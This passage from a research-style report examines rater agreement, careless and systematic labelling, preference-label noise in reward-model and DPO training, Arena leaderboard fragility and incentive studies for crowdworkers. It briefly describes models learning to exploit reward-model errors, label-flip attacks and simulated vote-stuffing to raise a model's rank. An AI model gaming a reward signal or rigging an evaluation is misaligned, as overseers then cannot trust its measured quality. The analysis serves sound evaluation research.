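For HelpSteer2, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Over the same period, they clarified the guidelines and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Agreement between raters (kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.791, but because these changes happened together, it's unclear how much the clearer guidelines helped.

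### Four students with unlimited time

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how well people agree when carelessness isn't a problem. They recruited four computer science undergraduates, whom they describe as passionate about the field and committed to thoughtful work, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared models' responses to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", judging thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately.

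Comparing four pairs of models on five qualities gave 20 Fleiss' kappas, which ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged about 0.06. (The paper prints them multiplied by 100.) Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing raters who disagree with the others may not work for questions like these, because a careless vote looks the same as a sincere vote on a close call.

The students may have agreed most of the time despite their low kappas. Each kappa covers a single pair of models, and if all four students usually preferred the same model, it could be near zero even with high raw agreement, as with the two approvers. The results table doesn't report raw agreement, so this can't be ruled out. The students also didn't rate anything twice, so the study can't distinguish firm but different tastes from having no opinion. It does show that motivated people with plenty of time can have kappas as low as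 those of people who guess.

### Is disagreement information or error?

Many researchers in language processing now think disagreement between raters is worth keeping. Xu and colleagues distinguish annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse, from *human label variation*, which is legitimate disagreement between people with different perspectives. They argue that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself, because a model trained on merged labels learns an artificial consensus. They want datasets to include every rater's label, and raters to reflect the population the model will serve.

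Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in the preference dataset MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, after excluding the mildest disagreements. They sorted a sample of disagreements from each dataset by cause, and each could have several causes. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and a vague prompt in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or minded less, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste and that few are rater mistakes.

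A rate like 39% doesn't by itself favour either explanation. If 90% of careful people prefer the same response, four careful raters will split on 34% of items. Four raters will split just as often if all careful people agree but each rater guesses on one item in five.

The sorting by cause is better evidence, but Zhang and colleagues sorted only pairs on which raters had disagreed. Many pairs of responses differ in length or format, including pairs on which a rater guessed. Sorting a sample of pairs on which raters agreed would provide a control. If length differences were equally common in that sample, they would explain little of the disagreement.

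The older view is that disagreement between raters is mostly error, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cites Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) as an example. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position. It treats disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines as noise that researchers can usually resolve by fixing the task, but considers disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs worth recording.

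Raters often disagree with themselves, which is some evidence for the error view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same response only 68.0% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge the same responses twice, once by scoring each response and once by choosing between two. The weighted kappa was 0.50 between a student's own two sets of preferences and 0.40 between different students when they chose between two. If settled values caused most of the disagreement, students should have agreed with themselves much more than with each other. The change of format may explain part of the students' inconsistency, since only about a quarter of the items that were contentious in one format were contentious in the other.

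Raters may also disagree because they read the question differently, even when they share the same values. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. All three would give the same answers if asked again, so a consistency test wouldn't catch the problem. The remedy is a clearer question, and training a separate model for each group would be a mistake.

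HealthBench offers some support for this explanation. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Still, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels themselves, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. That remainder includes physicians' considered views of particular answers as well as momentary lapses. A physician who skimmed a tenth of the cases at random would add to the remainder and might not look unusually strict or lenient, so the low figure for leniency doesn't show that the physicians were attentive.

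Researchers can separate some of these causes with more information about the raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. In tests on synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining raters' labels. This makes sense because random clicks shouldn't line up with background. But two people of the same age and nationality can sincerely disagree about a poem, and a method that looks only for group differences could mistake their disagreement for noise.

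Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the difficulty of an item from a rater's lasting habits and from situational noise such as tiredness. They also allow the true label to differ from person to person. Labels from a single sitting can't fully separate these personal differences from situational noise, because a rater who differs from everyone else on one item may have an unusual view or may have been distracted.

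### Agreement without effort

Real careless raters may use a quick rule instead of choosing at random like the ones described so far, and then their agreement can be very high. The rule could be based on length or fluency. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, longer answers look more helpful, and raters may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. If two raters always pick the longer response, they agree 100% of the time. Their kappa is also 1, provided the longer response is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

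Not all raters use length as a shortcut for judging quality. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how long a response should be, and in the filtered HelpSteer2 data the correlation between response length and helpfulness score was only 0.08. Raters can share other mistakes, though. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for grading extracted facts, warns that graders can agree because they have all misunderstood a guideline in the same way.

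In *TaP* (2025), language models choosing between two responses or a tie agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that models tended to agree more than people did, and they suggest that this may reflect a shared bias.

Shared shortcuts are a particular problem for employers who use agreement to find bad raters. In a hypothetical group of ten raters, eight always choose the longer response without reading either one. The other two read both, and each picks the better response 90% of the time. The longer response is better in half of the pairs. Each of the eight then agrees with the other nine raters 89% of the time on average, while each careful rater agrees with the other nine 54% of the time. An employer who dismissed the two raters with the lowest agreement would dismiss both careful raters.

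## How much harm do careless labels do?

An employer who can't tell which raters are careless has to use their labels too. Careless raters who guess at random do less damage than one might expect, but a minority who all take the same shortcut can reverse a result.

### Random labels shrink differences

Suppose 75% of careful people prefer response A to response B, and raters judge 80% of items with care (η = 0.8) and choose at random on the rest. Response A then gets (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 70% of the labels. Its lead over an even split falls from 25 points to 20, which is 25 times η. For any η above zero, A stays ahead on average.

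An analyst who knows η can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed lead by η, but this also multiplies the sampling error by 1/η. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the same precision takes about 1/η² times as many labels: 1.56 times at η = 0.8, 4 times at 0.5 and 100 times at 0.1. The rule is exact for evenly split pairs. In the 75% example the factor is 1.75, because shares nearer to half vary more from sample to sample. A developer who pays $0.50 a label at η = 0.8 is in effect paying about $0.78 for each careful label.

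Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived a corresponding rule for training, using the fraction of labels flipped, ε, instead of the fraction guessed. When the two kinds of example are hard to tell apart, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A guess is wrong half the time, so guessing on 20% of items flips 10% of labels, and 1 − 2ε equals η. Some of the experiments below count flips and others count guesses, so a flip rate has to be doubled before the two can be compared.

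### When the average is no comfort

Shrinkage describes what happens over many labels, but a single item may have only a few. With five careful raters and a 75% preference for A, the majority picks B about 10% of the time. At η = 0.8, it does so 16% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also used panels of five when they reported that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped. Errors on single items matter more to a developer who uses the majority label as the correct answer to a test question than to one training a reward model, which learns from what thousands of pairs have in common.

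More labels don't help if the errors mostly favor one kind of answer. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer a short answer to a long one, and again 20% of labels are careless. If the careless labels are coin flips, the short answer gets 58% of the labels and wins. If they all favor the long one, the short answer gets 48% and loses, and collecting another 10,000 labels would only make the wrong result look more certain.

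### Random votes on a leaderboard

Arena's visitors have no stake in their votes, but the votes feed a leaderboard that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes as a widely cited measure of model quality. Zhao and colleagues tested how much indifferent voters could distort the leaderboard. They took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and recalculated it after replacing 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones. In a separate test, they simulated a developer who casts a share of the votes for a favoured model.

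| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random | 10% cast for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |

With 10% random votes, one of the three models rose five places and another fell five. The one that rose had fallen two places at 5%. These shifts are more likely due to chance in which votes changed than to a steady effect of carelessness.

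A rough calculation supports that reading. The three models together appear in under 10% of the votes, or at most about 1,800 each on average. Replacing a tenth of 1,800 votes with coin flips typically changes a model's total by nine or ten wins, ignoring ties. Chance differences in which 1,800 votes the site collected change it by about 21. The ranks in the middle of the table were therefore uncertain before anyone added a random vote, and the simulation mostly shows how close together those models are. The simulation covers only three models, and Zhao and colleagues say they can't estimate the real share of apathetic voters. Their study of four students suggests that low agreement wouldn't identify such voters either.

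The votes cast for a favoured model had a more consistent effect. At 10%, all three models rose, by between 4 and 11 places.

A few votes can also decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. In both, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. On MT-bench, where expert raters judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

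This is a worst case, because the search picks the most damaging votes, which a careless visitor wouldn't do. The search also detects a narrow lead rather than carelessness. When Huang and colleagues ran it on 109,892 NBA basketball games, they found that removing 17 of them would change the top team.

Guesses do the most harm when one model is much stronger than the other, as the two Arena votes illustrate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses for its scores, a vote moves a score in proportion to how surprising it is. If the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it. Careful voters produce nine wins for every loss, so the two effects cancel. Voters who flip coins produce as many losses as wins, which lowers the favourite's score. Between evenly matched models, coin flips don't favour either one on average. Two equally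 good models could therefore end up with different scores because the site matched one of them with weak opponents more often.

### Corrupting the training data on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early training experiment. They treated a large reward model's preferences between pairs of summaries or chatbot replies as correct, corrupted a chosen share of these labels, and used the result to train a much smaller model with direct preference optimization. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the large reward model scored the trained model's output above that of the same model before this training.

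Researchers corrupted labels by flipping them at random, by making flips more likely on close pairs, or by adding random error to the reward model's scores before comparing them. At the same flip rate, all three methods did similar harm. Below 30%, each 10-point increase in the flip rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the drop was 20 to 30 points for each 10-point increase. Even at 45%, the trained model won more than half the time.

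Those rates describe very careless raters. Flipping 30% of labels at random is equivalent to guessing on 60% of items, and flipping 45% to guessing on 90%. The 1/η² rule may explain why the losses accelerate. Under that rule, 100 labels are worth about 64 careful ones when 10% are flipped, 16 at 30%, 4 at 40%, and 1 at 45%.

Gao and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage. Stronger regularization, which limits how far training can change the model or how closely it can fit the data, generally failed. Filtering the data worked better. Keeping only the pairs on which the reward model was at least 80% confident discarded more than half the data, but it improved the results for the two kinds of noise that fall mainly on close pairs. It didn't help with purely random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A rater who guesses without reading makes errors of this kind. The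 filter also used the same reward model that had defined the correct answers, and a developer who had such a model would have little need for raters.

More recent results show less harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with ratings picked at random from the whole scale, to imitate fatigue, misunderstanding and inattention. They tested the model on two standard benchmarks, where guessing would score about 50%.

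| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RewardBench, hard chat only | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 44.1% | 45.2% |

Randomizing a quarter of the labels lowered the score by four points on one benchmark and did not change it on the other. Moving every label one step up or down the scale made almost no difference, so raters who are slightly too generous or too harsh do little harm. Small differences in these results may be due to chance, though. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model scored 61.9% with half the labels random and 72.4% with three-quarters random, and the extra noise is unlikely to have helped. The data in the 0% row is also cleaner than most raw data because NVIDIA had already filtered the dataset.

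Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly as the square root of log M. This is a reason to expect guessing to do little harm in large datasets. In the simplest case of their formula, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, cutting the value of 300,000 labels by 36% (η = 0.8) would reduce the improvement by about 2%.

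The curve kept its shape in a test where 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, though a curve can keep its shape and still be lower overall. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy data needs more samples before the pattern emerges clearly. Their noise also fell mostly on close pairs, where choosing the slightly worse response does little harm to the model's training, whereas a rater who isn't reading will get easy pairs wrong too.

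### Wrong answer keys

Researchers disagree more sharply about how much mistakes in the answer key harm training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong answers, and measurable losses at 20–30%. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a measurable loss can still be small.

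Some errors in an answer key also do more harm than others. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer in the key misleads a model only if the model sometimes gives that answer and earns a reward for it. Otherwise, the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies how random grading errors affect a model's training. It defines J as the grader's chance of passing a correct solution minus its chance of passing a wrong one. In the paper's theory, errors that leave J above zero slow training but don't change the final accuracy, while a J below zero makes the model steadily worse. Experiments with a small model writing Python code showed the same switch at zero.

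For a grader who is always right when careful and flips a coin otherwise, J equals η. Choosing the wrong answer on purpose lowers J twice as much as guessing. A pool with 10% saboteurs and 90% careful graders has a J of 0.8, the same as a pool that guesses on 20% of items. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst output therefore does about as much damage as two who click at random.

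### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Rad and colleagues' graders mark fresh attempts throughout training, so random errors can average out. A preference dataset is fixed, and a reward model can memorise the mistakes in it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models do this, and that later training amplifies the errors as the chatbot learns to exploit them.

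Many researchers have therefore changed the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small. Write L for the loss on a pair as labelled and L′ for the loss if the label were reversed. Two of the methods that Im and Li list adjust for a known flip rate ε:

- Conservative DPO (cDPO) minimises (1 − ε)L + εL′. Each label counts as probably right, which keeps the model from becoming too sure of any one of them.
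- Robust DPO (rDPO) minimises [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε). If ε is correct, the contributions of the flipped labels cancel on average, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a loss whose values for the correct label (L) and the flipped label (L′) always add up to the same constant, C. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the average loss is (1 − 2ε)L + εC. As long as ε is below one half, the flips shrink the differences between good and bad models without changing which model is best. The tests included pairs of handwritten digits with 10% to 40% of labels flipped.

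Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lists distraction as one cause of flipped labels and estimates a separate flip probability for each item. In a related field, where agents learn from preferences between sequences of actions, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports a method whose results stay stable with up to 20% label error, while the results of individual competing methods fall by as much as 73% on particular datasets.

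None of these methods recovers the information lost when a rater guesses. Robust DPO divides by 1 − 2ε, so it magnifies the remaining noise as the flip rate ε approaches a half. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier methods for fixed datasets deal with random noise or a change in the data, but not with an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Raters who always prefer the longer answer aren't attackers, but their errors are also systematic, so a correction that assumes random flips won't remove them.

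### Harm to the measuring instrument

Gao and colleagues could measure how much noise hurt because they judged the results with an uncorrupted reward model, and Afsharrad and colleagues could do so because they had clean benchmarks. A developer whose raters label both the training data and the test comparisons has no clean standard for measuring the harm.

Suppose careless training labels have made a new model slightly worse, so that careful people prefer the old one 52% to 48%. The developer would need about 2,500 comparisons from careful raters for that lead to reach two standard errors. Raters with η = 0.5 would split 51% to 49%, so the developer would need about 10,000. With only 2,500, the developer could easily mistake the decline for chance.

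Careless labels do more harm when raters share a shortcut, because a decline in quality can then look like success. Raters who favour long answers will train a model to write them, and will then prefer those answers in the test.

Switching to an automated benchmark may not solve this. Zhao and colleagues note that the developers of AlpacaEval, WildBench, MixEval and Arena-Hard all supported their benchmarks by reporting a high correlation with Arena's human votes. If those votes favour long answers, a benchmark will look more accurate if it favours them too.

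## Do pay, penalties or a personal stake make raters more careful?

Employers could avoid much of this harm if raters took more care. To encourage that, they can raise pay, reward accuracy, threaten to reject bad work, explain what the work is for, or use raters who need the answer themselves. Researchers have tested all these approaches, mostly on Amazon's MTurk and mostly before chatbots existed. The tasks they used, such as checking whether a word was misspelled, usually had a correct answer, but there may be none when a rater compares two poems.

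### Higher pay and bonuses

In an early study, Mason and Watts (2009) had people put shuffled traffic-camera images in order at different rates of pay, and found that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not motivate them. The Penn Gazette reported that the data cast doubt on whether raises improve performance, but a higher flat rate is a weak test of this because it pays more for wrong answers as well as right ones.

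*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives on a task closer to AI rating, in which workers answered questions about the content of some material. Most of the incentives had little effect on accuracy. Workers were more accurate when a financial reward was combined with a request to think about how other workers would answer. Workers in India did worse than workers in the US under every scheme, which suggests something other than motivation, perhaps familiarity with the material, also mattered.

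With fourteen schemes tested at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one will seem to work by luck. The bonuses were also only 3 cents on top of 30.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested larger amounts in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They had 1,000 MTurk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words that contained 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned $0.50. Some workers got nothing more, some got an extra $1 whatever they found, and some got the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found.

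Both versions of the extra dollar raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3. Only about 47% of workers earned the conditional bonus, so it cost the researchers about 36 cents per additional mistake found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional bonus.

The size of the bonus mattered. In a follow-up, a bonus of 5 cents on the same 50-cent task made little or no difference, and each additional dollar on offer led workers to find about 1.4 more mistakes. Shaw and colleagues' bonus was the same proportion of pay, 3 cents on 30, so their weak results are little evidence of how larger bonuses would work. A very small bonus may even make performance worse. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answering IQ questions did worse for a tiny payment than for none.

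The task most like choosing between two chatbot responses was a spot-the-difference test. Ho and colleagues invited 800 workers to look at 20 pairs of images and say whether each pair was identical. Workers who could earn $1 for getting at least 80% right did better than workers who got the same dollar unconditionally, and both did better than workers who got only the basic 50 cents. Telling workers about the unconditional dollar before rather than after they accepted the job made no significant difference, so the dollar probably didn't improve their work by pleasantly surprising them.

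### The fear of rejection

On MTurk, an employer can reject a worker's submission, in which case the worker loses the payment and their approval rating falls. Ho and colleagues tested how much this threat matters by telling half of the proofreaders that finding at least one mistake guaranteed payment. The first mistake came before the third line. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

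The vague threat of rejection had about the same effect as a $1 bonus and cost the employer nothing. Ordinary pay on MTurk therefore already rewards quality, as long as workers believe that someone might check their work.

Ho and colleagues use the same idea to explain why an unconditional dollar helped. In their model, a worker weighs the chance of payment at each level of quality against the effort required, so higher pay gives the worker more to lose if the work is rejected. For example, if a worker thinks extra care raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%, that care is worth 7.5 cents on a 50-cent task and 22.5 cents on a $1.50 task.

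The paper's numbers don't fully support fear of rejection as the explanation. If it were the only reason, the unconditional dollar should have had no effect on workers whose acceptance was guaranteed. But the guarantee lowered the average number of mistakes found by 1.5 without the extra dollar and by only 1.3 with it. Since the dollar raised the average by 1.3 for workers without the guarantee, it must have raised it by about 1.5 for those with the guarantee. Some workers may not have believed the guarantee, and others may work harder for someone who pays well.

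Workers also did better when they didn't know exactly how many mistakes they had to find to earn a bonus. Ho and colleagues promised one group a bonus for finding five mistakes and another group the same bonus for finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers had found. The 25% target also came to about five, but the second group found 1.9 more mistakes than the first. The first group seems to have done slightly worse than workers offered no bonus. Asking for 100% was less effective than asking for 75%, perhaps because some workers gave up.

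AI companies should still tell raters their standards. A rater who doesn't know whether the company prefers short answers or thorough ones can't meet its standard by trying harder, whereas a proofreader can recognize a spelling mistake without knowing the target.

### Tasks on which effort makes little difference

Ho and colleagues then offered the same $1 bonus on two transcription tasks, one with handwritten text and the other with short clips of heavily accented speech.

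| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreading | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found, out of 20 |
| Spotting differences | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute | Better than every other pay scheme |
| Handwriting | No | No significant effect |
| Accented speech | No | No significant effect |

In the handwriting task, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little left to improve. The speech task is more informative because workers without a bonus got only 75.4% right. A bonus for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% still made no significant difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers had reached the limit of their ability.

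They recommend that employers run a small pilot at a flat rate and plot time against quality. If slower workers do no better, a bonus probably won't help. This is a sensible first check, but it can be misleading. People who struggle with an accent may replay a clip several times and still get it wrong, while a good listener needs to hear it only once. The plot could look flat, or even slope downwards, even though each worker would do worse by rushing.

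The same job rating AI outputs can include both kinds of task. Any patient rater can check whether a response used all six of the user's ingredients, but a rater without legal training may be unable to tell whether a legal argument relies on an outdated case, however large the bonus.

A bonus also has to improve labels by more than it raises their cost. In the proofreading experiment, the bonus raised the average cost of a worker by 94%, from $0.50 to $0.97. Suppose a similar bonus made raters judge all items carefully instead of 80% of them, raising the commitment rate η from 0.8 to 1. By the 1/η² rule, each label would be worth 56% more. The employer could get the same benefit for less by keeping the old pay and buying 56% more labels. If η started at 0.5, the bonus would have to raise it to about 0.7 to pay for itself.

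This comparison assumes that careless raters guess at random. If they take the same shortcut instead, even an expensive bonus may be worthwhile, as long as the employer doesn't pay it for agreeing with other raters.

### A month's income for the right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether people reason better for a very large reward. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi and offered them either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for a correct answer. The larger amount was more than the median student's monthly income.

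The students worked on problems that people often get wrong. Two came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an obvious answer is wrong but easy to disprove. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.

In other problems, participants estimated the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, or made a similar calculation about car accidents. In the mammogram problem, 1% of women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, because most positive results come from the much larger group of healthy women. In a third set of problems, participants chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Enke and colleagues gave the probability and card problems in both an abstract form and a more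 familiar one.

| Problem | Time per question, small bonus | Time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 s | 213 s | 38% | 48% |
| Probability, abstract | 303 s | 445 s | 11% | 8% |
| Probability, with frequencies and a diagram | 369 s | 560 s | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 175 s | 227 s | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about under-age drinking | 106 s | 135 s | 59% | 62% |

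The large bonus made students spend 39% longer on average, so they evidently cared about it. But only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points on the two abstract problems, but they could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points on the more familiar versions, so the large bonus may have helped with those too.

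Enke and colleagues conclude that effort helps people overrule a first impression, but that harder problems require "the right way of looking at the problem". Students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The large bonus also didn't make them much more confident, which may mean they knew the extra time wasn't helping. Economists and students who predicted the results expected much larger gains.

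When most raters lack the necessary skill, more effort can make their labels worse. If only 30% of careful raters recognise the better response, a rater who always guesses chooses it 50% of the time. A rater who judges carefully half the time and guesses otherwise (η = 0.5) chooses it 40% of the time, and one who is always careful (η = 1) only 30%.

Enke and colleagues also tested *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen, even an irrelevant one. They gave students a low or high number based partly on the last digit of their phone number, then asked them to estimate unrelated quantities, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Estimates rose by about half a point for each additional point in the irrelevant number, and the large bonus did not reduce this effect.

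Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people agree more readily with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. If an incentive of a month's income doesn't remove this anchoring effect, asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's may help more than a bonus.

However, the students had about an hour and could not take a course or consult a colleague. A contractor with months of work at stake could learn the subject, and an employer who pays for accuracy might attract people who already know it. The experiment shows that a large reward doesn't quickly give people a skill they lack, but it didn't test whether rewards lead people to learn one given more time.

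### Telling workers what the work is for

Employers can also try to make the work feel worthwhile. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 MTurk workers in the US and India to mark cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, after which they could continue for as long as they liked.

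One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells. A second group received only instructions for marking "objects of interest". A third received the same instructions and a warning that nobody would record their work.

| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
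| Marked at least five images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Chandler and Kapelner found that people did more work when they knew its purpose, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Expecting the work to be discarded had no clear effect on how much people did, but it lowered accuracy at two pixels by 7.2 percentage points in the main analysis.

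The table shows a smaller drop of 3.7 points because it weights workers equally, while the main analysis weights images equally. So the workers who marked the most images in the third group were probably among the least accurate. This matters to buyers of labels because prolific workers supply most of the dataset. Across all groups, accuracy was 14 points lower on images that workers marked after their first ten.

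It isn't clear that the third group did worse because the work felt pointless. When asked afterwards, they rated it almost as meaningful as the second group did. Chandler and Kapelner offer the simpler explanation that workers who know nobody will check have no incentive to mark the cells precisely. More workers also left the third group before marking an image, so the real effect on accuracy could be larger.

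The third group is also the clearest example of people with no stake in the result. They knew their work would make no difference, yet they placed 88% of the marks within five pixels of the right spot, which they could not have done by clicking at random. Having nothing to gain from accuracy made them somewhat less careful, but most still did the task.

People rating AI outputs might not do as well as workers marking cells, because they can choose between two responses without reading either, whereas marking a cell requires looking at it. Telling raters about the product they are improving still costs little, and workers in Chandler and Kapelner's first group accepted slightly lower hourly earnings. But the evidence suggests that employers should expect more labels from it, not necessarily better ones.

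### People who need the answer themselves

The person who asked a question has a reason to care about the answer, and usually knows more than an outsider about what would be useful. Research on search engines has compared these two groups.

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, asked three kinds of judge whether documents were relevant to a search. "Gold" judges were experts in the task behind the search topic and had created the topic themselves. "Silver" judges were task experts who had not created the topic, and "bronze" judges were neither task experts nor topic creators. Agreement between the groups was low. Bailey and colleagues concluded that gold judges were preferable, but that bronze judges might be an acceptable substitute, with some caution when comparing search systems.

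Earlier studies had found that low agreement on individual documents made little difference to how search engines ranked against each other. A developer may therefore be able to use outsiders to find out which of two models is better overall, but should ask the person who received an answer whether it helped them.

We can't tell from the study how much the gold judges' stake mattered, because they also knew what the search was meant to find. Expertise doesn't easily explain their disagreements with the silver judges, since both groups had the same kind. To separate knowledge from motivation, researchers could give outsiders a detailed description of the searcher's purpose and measure how much they still disagreed with the gold judges.

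In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2024), Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft used careful feedback from real searchers as the standard for choosing a language model and its instructions. The chosen model was about as accurate as human labellers. This design can test how well models and labellers predict what searchers want, but it can't show that searchers judge well, because it counts their judgements as correct by definition.

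Chatbot users have the same advantage over paid raters, but less reason to use it. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes users as the best judges of answers to their own questions, but warns that they have no incentive to be careful when choosing between two ChatGPT responses. Like Arena's voters, users already have both answers before they choose.

Cai and Li model this with the same commitment rate η that Liu and colleagues use for paid raters. Suppose raters guess at random when they aren't careful. A user who is careful on half of the items, and chooses the better answer 95% of the time when careful, will be right about 73% of the time overall. A paid rater who is careful on 95% of items, but recognises the better answer in 75% of them, will be right about 74% of the time. In this example, better supervision almost exactly makes up for the paid rater's ignorance of what the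 user wanted.

Which effect is larger depends on the question. A paid rater can judge a recipe conversion almost as well as the cook who asked for it, but only the person who asked for help with a difficult email to their sister knows whether the draft sounds like them. A study could measure the difference directly by randomly assigning real conversations to be rated by the user, a paid outsider, or an outsider who has read the user's explanation.

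### Having to explain a judgement

Employers can give raters a personal stake without paying them more by asking them to explain their judgements. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and found that it encourages careful, self-critical thought only when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people reached the judgement than with the result. People must also think that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.

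People who know what their audience wants can simply agree with it. For example, a rater who knows that the reviewer likes detailed answers can pass the review by choosing the longer response and praising its detail. People who have already committed to a decision may put their effort into defending it, so a rater who is asked for a reason only after choosing may give a good defence of a careless choice.

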